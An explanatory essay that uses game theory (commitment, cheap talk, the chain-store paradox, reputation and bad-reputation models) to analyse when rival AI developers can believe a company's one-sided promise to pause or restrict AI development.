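# When rivals believe a one-sided AI safety promise: reputation, costly signals and bluffing

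## What makes a promise to hold back believable

A unilateral safety commitment is a developer's or government's public promise to pause, limit or refuse to deploy AI, made without waiting for rivals to promise the same. Some are pause commitments, which are promises to stop training or release under stated conditions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Others are outright refusals, such as Google's 2018 promise to no longer develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford recounts in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that Google made this promise after employees protested its part in the Pentagon's Project Maven, and removed it in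 early 2025.

Competitors have more reason than anyone to ask whether such a promise will last, since relying on one that does not may lose a company its market or a state some of its security. Game theorists call a promise credible when its audience believes it because they expect keeping it to be the promiser's best or only choice when the time comes. Sincerity is not enough, because a chief executive may mean every word of a pledge and still find, a year and a half later, that investors and a competitor's product launch have made breaking it the better choice.

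### Promises, threats and assurances

A threat announces harm if the other side acts, while a promise commits the speaker to something the other side wants. Most unilateral safety commitments are assurances, which are promises not to do something the other side fears. A developer considering a pause fears that a competitor will use the time to pull ahead, and a competitor that pledges to hold back is trying to remove that fear.

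The economist Schelling (1956) pointed out in *An Essay on Bargaining* that nobody has to carry out a threat that succeeds, but a promise that succeeds must still be kept. A government that deters an attack by threatening retaliation never has to retaliate, whereas a developer whose pledge persuades a rival to wait must also wait, just when a release would catch the rival unprepared.

Pledges also differ in their conditions. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks the safety practices of AI companies, recommends that companies tie some commitments to warning signs, so that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on what to do if the signs appear. For measures that would be costly and ineffective if one company took them alone, it recommends that the company commit to act if it gets assurance that all other frontier labs will too, and explain how it could get that assurance.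 Only the pledge tied to warning signs is unilateral, which matters a good deal for how rivals respond.

### Binding oneself

Schelling gives the example of a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000, which the seller knows. To persuade the seller that he will not pay more than $16,000, the buyer can make that claim true. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, so refusing is his best choice, and he need only show the seller the contract. In Schelling's words, the tactic consists of "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice".

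The buyer's bet with a third party works as a commitment only under conditions that are hard to meet. The seller has to see the bet and understand it. The seller may also offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, which only moves the bargaining to the third party. A commitment is therefore about as firm as the most easily persuaded person who can undo it. Schelling contrasts an executive that is free to negotiate, and whose partners expect it to give way, with one whose position is fixed by a law that the legislature will not meet in time to change. A company policy that the company's own board can amend next month is closer to the free executive. A player can also stake its reputation, but only if both the original promise and its later conduct are public. Any loophole that the other side can see weakens the commitment.

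A promise can also fail because the two sides have no way to make it binding, even when both want to. Schelling imagines a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go, and a prisoner who would gladly swear never to inform on him, but they may find no way to make the oath binding. He says that neither persons nor nations have a simple, universal way to commit themselves, so who can commit, and how, is mostly a question about institutions. Dividing the bargain into small steps can partly solve the problem. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does, each is tempted to cheat once the other has paid. If they pay in small instalments, neither ever risks more than one instalment. Two developers that held back a month at a time, each watching the other, would be using the same method.

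Reinhard Selten later turned Schelling's concern into a formal test. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, records that Selten and his colleague John Harsanyi credited Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on the ability to make firm commitments. Gul (1997), in *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists*, explains Selten's test with two brothers. The older boy has taken a toy from the younger. If either complains, their parents will take away all the toys and send both boys to their room, the worst outcome for each. The younger threatens to complain unless he gets the toy back. The older reasons that once he has refused, his brother will gain nothing by complaining, so he keeps the toy.

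Selten's requirement, which he called subgame perfection, is that a player's plan be the best available in every situation that could arise, including those the players do not expect to reach. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* describes threats and promises that fail this requirement as empty. Suppose a rival believes a pledge of restraint and holds back. If it is not then in the promiser's interest to hold back too, a rival who can work this out has no reason to believe the pledge.

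### The Hold and Release game

A small game shows how much a pledge's believability depends on what each side stands to gain. Two developers each have a finished system whose safety is in doubt. Each chooses to Hold or Release without seeing the other's choice. The table gives one developer's payoffs under three assumptions about the situation. The other developer has the same payoffs with the roles reversed. Only the order and relative size of the numbers matter.

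| Game | Both hold | Hold alone | Release alone | Both release | Best reply if rival holds | Best reply if rival releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Release | Release |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Hold | Release |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 5 | −2 | Release | Hold |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a pledge to hold is not credible because releasing always scores higher: 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival releases. Wildeford thinks AI companies face the same problem: all would be better off if everyone kept to strong safety practices, but a company that alone cuts corners can gain a technological lead or critical market share.

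Suppose one developer finds a perfect version of Schelling's device, so that it cannot release, and its rival fully believes this. The rival still releases, because it gets 5 points by releasing and only 3 by holding back. The developer that bound itself gets 0, one point less than if it had stayed free to release.

The stag hunt is named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch rabbits alone. Here releasing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because a dangerous product would bring lawsuits as well as sales. Each developer now does best to hold if the other holds. If the rival thinks the pledger will hold with probability *p*, it expects 3*p* from holding and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* from releasing, so it prefers to hold once *p* exceeds one half. A pledge that raises the rival's estimate above one half therefore leads it to hold, and both developers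 get 3.

In chicken, named after two drivers heading towards each other, releasing alone again pays 5, but if both release, the result is a disaster that leaves each with −2. A rival that believes a pledge to hold expects 3 from holding and 5 from releasing, so it releases. The pledger then gets 0 by holding and −2 by releasing, so it keeps its word. The pledge is therefore believable, but believing it leads the rival to release. Schelling describes a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop, so that the other driver, seeing this, has to yield. A developer that pledges to hold does the opposite, because it commits itself to yielding.

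In two of these three games, a fully convinced rival goes ahead anyway, so whether a rival believes a pledge and whether that belief makes it hold back are separate questions. Showing that a company's pause was sincere, or even irrevocable, answers only the first question.

A conditional pledge can do better. Suppose the rival moves first and visibly, and the pledger has bound itself to copy the rival's move. The rival then gets 3 for holding and 1 for releasing in the prisoner's dilemma, or 3 and −2 in chicken, so it holds in both games. But the pledger must be able to bind itself, and how much binding it needs depends on the game. The stag hunt requires none, because copying the rival is already the best reply. In the prisoner's dilemma, the pledger must commit to giving up a payoff of 5 after the rival holds, though it would answer a release with a release anyway. In chicken, it must also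 commit to releasing after the rival releases, which gives it −2 instead of the 0 it could get by holding. Schelling noted that this last kind of commitment is both a promise and a threat, because the player must commit to doing the opposite of what it would otherwise do, whichever move the rival makes. The assumption that the rival moves first and visibly is also demanding, since companies train AI systems in private.

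### Types, and what conduct reveals about them

So far both players have known each other's payoffs, but rival developers don't have this information. One laboratory may regard releasing a dangerous system as nearly the worst thing it could do, while another treats it as a business risk, and both may publish much the same statement about safety. Harsanyi showed how to analyse such situations. As Gul describes the central idea, a player's "type" sums up all its relevant private characteristics, and the other players' beliefs are the probabilities they assign to each type it might be. They revise these beliefs when they see what the player does.

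Two types of developer are enough to start modelling pledges. A committed developer keeps its promise whatever the temptation, while an opportunist keeps it only while it benefits from doing so. In this example, the rival has stag-hunt payoffs, so it holds back if it thinks the pledger is more than 50% likely to hold back. It starts out believing that 40 in every 100 developers are committed and that the other 60 are opportunists with prisoner's dilemma payoffs, who will certainly release.

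If developers lose nothing by pledging, all 100 will pledge, including the opportunists, who gain when a rival holds back (5 instead of 1). The rival therefore learns nothing from a pledge, still puts the chance of a committed type at 40 per cent, and releases. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium because both types act alike. In a separating equilibrium, the types act differently. This would happen if something about the pledge deterred every opportunist, so that only the 40 committed developers made it and a rival that heard one could be certain the developer was committed.

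A pledge may also deter only some opportunists. If half of them would lose too much by making it, 70 developers would pledge, of whom 40 would be committed. The rival's estimate of the chance that a pledging developer is committed would then rise to 40/70, or 57 per cent, and the rival would hold back. A pledge can thus be credible enough to act on even when more than two in five of those who make it are insincere. A costly signal, which is an act that some types would lose too much by imitating, would deter opportunists.

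### Cheap talk

A press release announcing a pause costs almost nothing and binds nobody, which makes it what economists call cheap talk. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that such statements can sometimes be believable, but that they do not always lead people to the best outcome available. In one example, a job applicant, Sally, knows her own ability and the employer does not. If she would be happy in a demanding job only if she is able, and in an easy one only if she is not, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can ask her. If she wants the demanding job in either case because it pays more, she will claim high ability whatever the truth, and the employer learns nothing. The second case applies to safety pledges that cost nothing whenever opportunists also want their rivals to hold back.

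A model that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982 covers the ground between these extremes. The speaker wants the listener to believe something somewhat, but not wildly, different from the truth. If the listener discounted whatever the speaker said, the speaker would exaggerate more. Crawford and Sobel showed that talk can still be informative if it is vague.

In an invented example, a developer privately knows how long it is prepared to pause, with all lengths from zero to ten months equally likely. It wants the rival to believe in a pause one month longer than the truth, and it minds an error equally in either direction. The rival matches its own pause to its best estimate of the developer's. The rival can't rely on exact figures because the developer would inflate them, but two vague claims can still be credible. The rival takes "a short pause" to mean up to three months,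 or 1.5 on average, and "a long pause" to mean three to ten months, or 6.5 on average. A developer prepared to wait two months wants the rival to believe in three. The first claim leaves the rival's estimate 1.5 months from that target and the second leaves it 3.5 months away, so the developer tells the truth. A developer prepared to wait exactly three months is indifferent between the claims. If the developer wanted to exaggerate by two and a half months or more, even these vague claims would stop being credible. Claims can be more precise when the two sides' interests are closer.

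Farrell and Rabin point out that there is always another equilibrium, which they call babbling, in which listeners ignore all talk and speakers therefore have no reason to make it informative. They think this is an absurd prediction for people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. They argue that people start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

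They propose two tests for talk about what the speaker intends to do. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true, and only then. It is self-committing if a speaker who thinks the listener believes her has an incentive to do as she said. In the prisoner's dilemma, "I will hold" fails both tests. In chicken, it is self-committing but not self-signalling, because a developer would rather have its rival expect a release, since the rival would then hold.

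Economists disagree about the stag hunt. "I will hold" is self-committing there, because a developer that expects its rival to hold does best by holding. Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that this is not enough to make the promise believable. A developer that means to release also gains if its rival holds (2 versus 1 in the payoffs above), so it would make the same promise. The promise therefore, he argued, "conveys no information about what the players will do". His objection applies even when both sides prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome and both know it.

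Farrell and Rabin accept the logic of Aumann's objection but doubt its conclusion. They suspected that talk would do a good deal to get both hunters to hunt the stag. Farrell had earlier suggested that the force of the objection depends largely on when the speaker decides. If she chooses before speaking, the objection is compelling. If she speaks first, she may conclude that the listener will believe her, which makes keeping her word her best choice.

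Talk might also help by changing what rivals expect of one another. Myerson argues that in a stag hunt where everyone expects aggression, a single player who turns friendly only hurts itself, and expectations change only when someone the others regard as a leader or an authority points them to the better equilibrium. A prominent developer's pledge could do this even if it revealed nothing about the developer's character, provided that rivals took it as a cue and believed the others would too.

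Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the dispute with 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all of them students. They played ten rounds in anonymous pairs, with changing partners. In most sessions, one member of each pair marked a slip of paper to say which move he or she intended to play. Charness used three versions of the stag hunt and added a prisoner's dilemma for comparison. In the strictest stag hunt, a player needed to be seven-eighths sure that a partner would cooperate for cooperating to be the better choice.

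| What Charness's subjects did | Senders who announced cooperation | Of these, senders who cooperated | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no message | – | – | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message before choice | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, choice before message | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before choice | 79% | 10% | 2% |

Costless written messages raised joint cooperation in the stag hunt from 16 to 86 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such messages carry no information. The same kind of message had almost no effect in the prisoner's dilemma, where only 7 of the 71 senders who promised to cooperate did so. By breaking the promise, a sender gained 30 pesetas (about 20 US cents) if the partner cooperated and avoided a larger loss if the partner defected. The subjects seem to have had few scruples about breaking a written promise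 when the payoffs favoured it.

Communication helped less in other experiments. Clark, Kay and Sefton (2000), in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, let both players send messages at once in a game like Aumann's. By Charness's account of their results, players announced the cooperative move 81 per cent of the time but played it only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent when they could not communicate. The efficient outcome remained the exception. When Charness used the same payoffs but let only one player send a message, both cooperated in 84 per cent of pairs. He suggests several possible explanations, including that two simultaneous messages are harder to interpret, but settles on none. All these subjects played for small sums against strangers they could not identify afterwards, so the percentages are a poor guide to how companies with billions at stake and a reputation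 to protect would behave. The contrast between the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma is a more reliable finding, because Charness drew both groups from the same student population and gave them the same means of communicating.

The results also supported Farrell's point about timing. When senders had to choose their move before writing the message, and everyone knew this, joint cooperation fell to 38 per cent, and on the most cautious statistical test Charness could not distinguish the result from play without messages. Schlag and Vida (2015) find a similar difference in theory by modelling talk about future plans separately from talk about past actions. So a rival weighing a pledge to hold back needs to consider when the pledger decides as well as the pledger's payoffs. Making a promise of restraint may persuade a developer to keep it if the developer has not yet decided on its next release.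 But if its board has already approved a launch, Aumann's objection applies in full, and outsiders can rarely tell whether the decision has been made.

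## How a record of kept promises builds a reputation

But outsiders can often see whether a developer kept its earlier promises. Game theorists define a player's reputation as the probability that others assign to its being a committed type, given its record. In the chain-store paradox, which Reinhard Selten published in 1978, even a long record does not change what others expect a player to do. This is puzzling because a developer that has held back five times seems more likely to hold back a sixth time.

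### The chain-store paradox

A chain has shops in twenty towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop. If it does, the chain either starts a price war or shares the market. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) analyses a version in which the chain gets more than 1 if the competitor stays out, 0 if the chain shares and −1 if the chain fights. The competitor gets 0 by staying out, gains if it enters and the chain shares, and loses if it enters and the chain fights. If there were only one town, the chain would share, because 0 is better than −1, so the competitor would enter.

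Selten argued that a chain with twenty towns would never fight an entrant, even though fighting the early ones seems a good way to frighten off the later ones. In the last town, nobody is left to frighten, so the chain shares the market, whatever it did before. A fight in the nineteenth town therefore can't affect the twentieth, so the chain shares in the nineteenth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. It also applies to promises. If everyone knows that a developer will gain by breaking its last promise, the developer has no reputational reason to keep any earlier promise, and no rival relies on any of them.

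The conclusion is hard to believe, even though the logic seems sound. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, a set of MIT lecture notes, asks what the 101st competitor should do if the chain has fought the first hundred. In theory it should enter because the chain won't fight, though that prediction has just failed a hundred times. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, traced the problem to the assumption that everyone knows the chain's payoffs, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Under this assumption, nobody doubts what type of player the chain is, so competitors can't learn anything about it from its conduct.

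### A little doubt is enough

Both pairs of economists added a small doubt among competitors about what kind of chain they face. In Kreps and Wilson's model, competitors think the chain might enjoy fighting, while in Milgrom and Roberts's they think it might be following a simple rule of repeating its past behaviour. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight, because sharing the market even once would reveal that it is ordinary.

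A two-round example shows how this works for promises. A developer makes two promises in succession, each to hold back one system. Observers rely on a promise if they think the probability that the developer will keep it is at least 1/2. If they rely on it, the developer earns 1 by keeping it and 2 by breaking it. If they don't, the developer earns 0 and they learn nothing about the promise. Observers initially put the probability that the developer is committed at 0.3. If there were only one promise, an opportunist would break it, so observers would put the probability of its being kept at 0.3 and wouldn't rely on it.

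With two promises, an opportunist still breaks the second if it gets the chance. Suppose opportunists always broke the first one too. A kept promise would then prove that the developer was committed, and observers would rely on its second promise. That would give an opportunist a reason to keep the first promise and break the second, since it would earn 3 instead of the 2 from breaking the first. Now suppose opportunists always kept the first promise. Observers would learn nothing, their belief would stay at 0.3, and they would ignore the second promise. An opportunist would then do better to break the first promise and earn 2 than to keep it and earn 1.

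So opportunists must keep the first promise some of the time, and the right frequency turns out to be 3/7. Of every 100 developers, all 30 committed ones keep the first promise, and so do 30 of the 70 opportunists. Observers therefore expect the developer to keep it with probability 0.6, and they rely on it. Of the 60 developers that keep it, half are committed, so a kept promise lifts the observers' belief from 0.3 to 1/2:

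0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 1/2

At a belief of exactly 1/2, observers are indifferent between relying on the second promise and not relying on it. In equilibrium, they rely on it half the time. Keeping the first promise is then worth 1 + ½ × 2 = 2 to an opportunist, the same as breaking it, so the opportunist is willing to do either.

The prospect of a second round has made observers rely on a developer they would otherwise have ignored, and it also lowers the prior probability of commitment they need. Half of the developers that keep the first promise must be committed, so the share keeping it is twice the committed share and reaches one half when the committed share is 1/4. With three rounds to go, a kept promise only has to raise that probability to 1/4. The share keeping it can then be four times the committed share, so a prior of 1/8 is enough. Each further round halves the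 required prior.

| Promises still to come | Lowest prior at which observers rely on the next one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/8 |
| *n* | (1/2)ⁿ |
| 10 | 1/1,024 |

The threshold in Kreps and Wilson's model has the same form. With comparable payoffs, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain likes fighting keeps competitors away whenever more than ten towns remain.

If the developer in the example makes ten promises instead of two, an opportunist keeps the first eight, keeps the ninth with probability 3/7, and breaks the tenth if anyone relies on it. Both types act alike during the first eight rounds, so the observers' belief stays at 0.3. They are right to rely on each promise when it is made, but they learn nothing about the developer's type from the eight kept promises. Google's promise about weapons and surveillance stood for nearly seven years, but in this model a rival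 should expect a long spell of restraint from an opportunist too.

The result also requires the developer to be patient. If it values a payoff in the next round at less than half of the same payoff now, it will break its first promise no matter how many would follow, because getting 1 now and 2 later is worth less to it than getting 2 now. A company about to run out of money might be in that position. Milgrom and Roberts found that the more often a firm can use a reputation, the more the reputation is worth and the more the firm will pay to acquire it.

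Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that reputation can still matter when every competitor knows the chain store's payoffs, provided each is unsure whether the others know them. By the same reasoning, even if every rival privately considers a developer an opportunist, the developer might keep its word to protect its standing with rivals it believes are undecided.

### What a patient player can secure

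These results depend on which committed type the observers suspect. If they think the chain might always share, for instance, Selten's outcome is unchanged. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed in 1986 that a theorist can support a wide range of outcomes by choosing the suspected type to fit. Kreps and Wilson had suspected as much, and they conceded that game theory doesn't determine which initial doubts to assume.

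Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, got round this by calculating the least that a player can be sure of getting. Their theorem has four conditions:

- One long-lived player faces a sequence of opponents who each play only once.
- Each opponent sees everything that happened before.
- Both sides choose their moves at the same time in each round.
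- Observers give some positive probability, however small, to the long-lived player being a type that always makes one particular move, the one to which it would most like to bind itself publicly.

The payoff the long-lived player would get by binding itself in this way is its Stackelberg payoff. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own plan. In every such equilibrium, the long-lived player gets at least a minimum payoff that approaches its Stackelberg payoff as it becomes more patient.

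The proof works by counting the rounds in which a kept promise surprises observers. Suppose observers respond as the developer wishes whenever they think it at least 50 per cent likely to keep its promise, and they start out thinking there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is committed. Each time it keeps a promise they thought less than 50 per cent likely to be kept, their belief that it is committed more than doubles. A probability can't exceed 1, so this can happen at most nine times, and observers respond as the developer wishes in every other round.

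This example scores a round of trusted restraint as 1 and an untrusted one as 0 at worst, and assumes that all nine surprises come at the start. A developer that values each round at 99 per cent of the one before can then secure at least 91 per cent of what full trust would bring. If it values each round at 90 per cent of the one before, it can be sure of only 39 per cent. Wolitzky adds that the observers may never conclude that the player is committed, but it is enough that they come to expect it to act as a committed player would.

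Observers must also be able to see what the developer does when they don't trust it. This isn't possible in the two-round example, where a developer that starts with too little trust never gets a chance to prove itself. Levine and Fudenberg warn that their result needs modifying when players move in turn, because different strategies can then look the same to observers. Rivals can see a pause that is already under way, even if they ignore it. But if a developer promises to pause only if tests reveal a danger, rivals can't see whether it keeps its word until a danger appears.

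Under the theorem, which reputation is worth having depends on the game. In the stag hunt set out earlier, it is a reputation for restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma, a reputation for holding doesn't stop the rival from releasing. In chicken, the rival holds only if it expects the developer to release, so a patient developer facing a series of short-lived opponents has good reason to become known as reckless.

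### When the observer is a rival

The opponents in the theorem are much like customers who buy once and leave. But rival laboratories and states play many rounds and make their own plans, so they also have to consider how the developer will respond to their actions.

Suppose a developer has held back several times while its rival raced ahead. In a stag hunt, a short-lived rival would need only to predict that the developer will hold back this time. A long-lived rival also needs to know what will happen after it starts to hold back too. It may suspect that the developer plans to hold back until the rival does the same, and then release. As Wolitzky explains, the developer can't refute this suspicion by holding back, however often it does so, because the suspected plan also requires it to hold back until the rival changes course.

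A reputation is also harder to build when the rival is as patient as the developer. A more patient developer is willing to spend longer proving itself, but an equally patient rival needs more convincing before it responds. Martin Cripps and Jonathan Thomas showed in 1997 that reputation can then fail even when two players want the same thing. In their game, each player gets 1 if both choose the same good action and 0 otherwise, and each may be a type that always chooses that action. Some equilibria still give both players almost nothing.

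A long-lived player can still guarantee itself a minimum payoff against a long-lived opponent, but *Reputation in perturbed repeated games* shows that this minimum is generally lower than Levine and Fudenberg's. The payoff it can secure depends on the kind of reputation it wants. According to Wolitzky, a player much more patient than its opponent can get the benefit of being known for a move, such as a price war, that already leaves the opponent as badly off as the player can make it. Since no change in the player's behavior could leave the opponent worse off, the opponent may as well respond to the move it expects.

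In the stag hunt, a developer that pauses lets its rival earn 3, when by releasing it could hold the rival to 1. The rival has much to lose if the developer starts releasing, and the reputation result for long-lived rivals guarantees the developer only 1, the payoff when both release. Against such rivals, the theory supports a reputation for toughness better than a reputation for restraint. This weakens a developer's grounds for hoping that its rivals will relax after watching it pause a few times.

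A reputation for conditional restraint is more promising than one for always holding. Suppose that two players face a prisoner's dilemma a large, known number of times, and each thinks there is a small chance that the other is committed to tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. Wolitzky notes that they will cooperate until the last few rounds. A rival that releases would lose the future cooperation of a tit-for-tat player, but not of a player that always holds.

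Reputation-building can also go badly when both sides do it. In the second model in Kreps and Wilson's paper, a single competitor may enter repeatedly, and the chain doesn't know whether it is the kind that enters no matter what. Each side wants the other to believe it will never give in. In every round, an ordinary player gives in with some small probability and otherwise keeps fighting, so both may lose money for a long time. Two laboratories that each wanted to be known for matching every release could end up in the same kind of contest, even if neither liked the pace.

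### Bad reputation

In the cases covered so far, concern for reputation has led players to behave at least as well as they otherwise would. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) constructed a case in which the wish to look good now destroys all the gains from doing business.

*Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024) uses the example of a car mechanic. Each customer's car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The customer loses more from the wrong repair than they gain from the right one. A good mechanic wants what the customer wants, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Later customers see which repairs the mechanic made but not what the cars needed.

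Suppose that customers would stop coming after 100 engine replacements in a row. A good mechanic has honestly replaced 99 engines, and the next car also needs a new one. If he replaces it, he loses all his future business, so he does a tune-up instead, which a bad mechanic would never do. The customer can predict that a good mechanic will give her a tune-up and a bad one will give her a new engine, whatever her car needs, so she stays away. Customers therefore stop coming after 99 replacements, which creates the same problem after 98, and so on down to none.

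Nobody ever hires the mechanic, however small the chance that he is bad, if he values the next job at more than three-quarters of the present one. This assumes that the right repair is worth 1 to the customer, that the wrong one leaves the customer worse off by 2, and that customers always hire a mechanic they know to be good. Patience, which helped the player in Levine and Fudenberg's theorem, therefore keeps the mechanic from getting any work.

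*When is Reputation Bad?* identifies two features behind the collapse. The short-lived players can decline to take part, and they may read any action that would attract them as a sign that the long-lived player is bad. Adding a few mechanics who are certain to make the right repair doesn't help much. Wolitzky explains that when both these mechanics and bad ones are rare, the good ones must be far more common than the bad ones to help. Sperisen (2015), in *Essays on Reputation and Repeated Games*, found that customers forgetting older jobs doesn't help either, at least when they remember a long stretch of recent ones.

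Warnings are probably the nearest equivalent in AI safety. A developer might ask others to join it in a pause whenever its private tests reveal a serious danger. The others can't see the tests, and they suspect that some developers would raise an alarm just to slow their competitors down. After two genuine alarms, an honest developer may keep quiet about a third danger because another request would make it look dishonest. Once the others realise this, they can trust neither its warnings nor its silence, and they have little reason to stay in the arrangement. A company known for caution might also withhold a safe system that would help defenders find software flaws, because releasing it would look careless to people who hadn't seen the tests.

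The full collapse seems less likely among AI developers for two reasons. The mechanic's trouble arises because customers can't see what the car needed, but a developer can show outsiders some of its test results. Ely and Välimäki also found that the losses can be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives. Rival laboratories have such objectives, which make a good reputation harder to earn with them but also give some protection against a bad one. A developer has less of this protection if its main audience is focused on the next day's headlines.

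### How closely AI development fits

AI development meets several of the conditions for building a reputation. A few well-known companies make public promises and expect to go on competing, and none can be sure of another's motives. Kreps and Wilson listed cartels and international diplomacy among the settings to which their analysis could apply, though historical evidence is needed to show whether states actually judge one another by past conduct.

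However, AI companies' records contain far fewer tests than the reputation models require. In Kreps and Wilson's model, observers learn nothing about the chain store when no competitor enters. Rivals likewise learn nothing from a pause commitment whose conditions have never arisen. A company may have had such a policy for three years without facing the choice that would reveal whether it is the type to keep its promise. Rivals may also take some time to discover a breach.

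A company can also tamper with its record, for example by rewriting an old policy. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) models a patient player that can erase its past actions. Building a reputation then takes longer, and others trust a player with a short record less when players can expect to last longer. A young laboratory with no record of broken promises may face the same distrust.

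Companies can change type as well. A new chief executive or new investors may care less about an old promise, so rivals have reason to discount it. But the possibility of such a change can also help reputations last. In *Reputation Effects*, Mailath (2007) describes a result he proved with Cripps and Larry Samuelson that reputations are only temporary. Wolitzky explains that when observers see conduct imperfectly, an opportunist with a good name cheats now and then, and observers eventually work out that it is an opportunist. If there is always a small chance that the player's type has changed, observers can never be sure, so the player always has a reason to keep proving itself.

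The committed type is a simplification, since few companies would keep a promise no matter how much they could gain by breaking it. *Trust and Betrayals* (2020) therefore studies a trust game in which even the better types are tempted to break their word. On this view, a good record shows that the temptations so far were too small to make the developer break its promises, and it is a weaker guide to what the developer will do when much more is at stake.

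The models give every round the same stakes, and this is where AI development differs from them most. A developer might keep ten promises about minor products and then face a decision worth more than all ten combined. It might also have very few rounds to build a record. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) shows that when one side's actions can end the game for good, the game may end before a reputation has time to form.

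## Why one decisive choice can outweigh a reputation

A developer that expects to compete for decades may still break its word if the immediate gain is large enough compared with what it would lose afterwards. Suppose its rivals' trust is worth *v* a year to it, perhaps because they hold back their own dangerous systems while they trust it. If it breaks a promise, it gains *g* once and loses their trust permanently. Let *d* be the weight it puts on a payoff next year compared with the same payoff now. At *d* = 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today.

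The breach costs the developer *dv* next year, *d*²*v* the year after, and so on. Call the total *L*. A year from now the losses still to come will look just as they do today, so *L* = *dv* + *dL*, which gives *L* = *v* × *d*/(1 − *d*). The developer keeps its promise only if

*g* ≤ *d*/(1 − *d*) × *v*

With *d* = 0.9 and *v* = 1, the limit is 9, so the developer will resist a one-time gain of up to nine times the yearly value of being trusted. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) addresses the commercial version of the problem, in which market forces have to make firms keep their agreements.

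The relationship may also end for reasons unrelated to the promise, such as the company failing or a rival winning the race outright. If the chance of this is 10 per cent a year, the weight on next year falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the limit falls to 0.81/0.19, or about 4.3.

| Yearly chance that the relationship ends | Weight on next year | Largest gain the developer will resist |
|---|---|---|
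| 0% | 0.90 | 9.0 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 4.3 |
| 25% | 0.675 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.8 |

Breaking the promise might end the competition by giving the developer a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on rivals and keep doing so. It would then no longer need their trust. If a breach has probability *q* of producing such a lead, and the developer values the lead at 30, its expected gain is 30*q*. Losing its rivals' trust, worth 9, matters only if the attempt fails, so the expected loss is 9(1 − *q*). The two are equal at *q* = 9/39, so the developer breaks its promise if it thinks the chance of success is above 23 per cent. If the relationship also has a 10 per cent chance of ending each year, the threshold falls to 12 per cent.

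The developer may be wrong about its chances, but a rival that suspects it of believing in a decisive lead has reason to doubt its promise, even if the rival thinks no such lead is possible. The prospect of a decisive lead also weakens smaller promises made earlier. If a developer expects trust to become worthless in three years, it loses only three years of trust by breaking a promise today, or 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 2.4. With one year left, it loses 0.9.

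### Honest while little is at stake

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain, such as a spymaster whose agent may be working for the enemy. The agent can show reliability only through actions, so an enemy agent sends accurate reports while the matters are minor, and lies when one comes up that is worth more than all the later chances to deceive. Sobel used the same theory to explain why long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts, and when someone gains by exploiting a good reputation.

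The early reports prove little for the same reason as the first eight promises in the ten-promise example, which opportunists kept too. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then leaves the observers' belief where it started:

0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.3

A record of kept promises is informative only to the extent that an opportunist would probably have broken one. If an opportunist keeps each small promise with probability 0.9, ten kept promises raise observers' belief that the company is not an opportunist from 0.3 to 0.55. Keeping one promise so difficult that only a tenth of opportunists would keep it raises that belief from 0.3 to 0.81. A rival reading a company's history should therefore consider how hard each promise was to keep, and can largely ignore how many there were.

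Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, applied Kreps and Wilson's model to a board that fills a post, such as the chairmanship of a trade union club, for five successive terms. The board can appoint a dull but safe candidate or an able one who may not share its aims. An able candidate who doesn't share them still follows the board's policy for the first three terms, because he wants to keep the job. They add that the board is better off not knowing whether he shares its aims, since it gets several terms of good work from someone it would otherwise never have appointed.

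*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) separates two effects of concern for reputation in a model of advisers who may be biased. This concern makes a biased adviser behave better now, which Morris calls the discipline effect, and it may also help the listener find out who is biased, which he calls the sorting effect. Small safety promises can have a strong discipline effect and no sorting effect, because an opportunistic company really does hold back on minor systems, but its restraint is no evidence about what it will do later.

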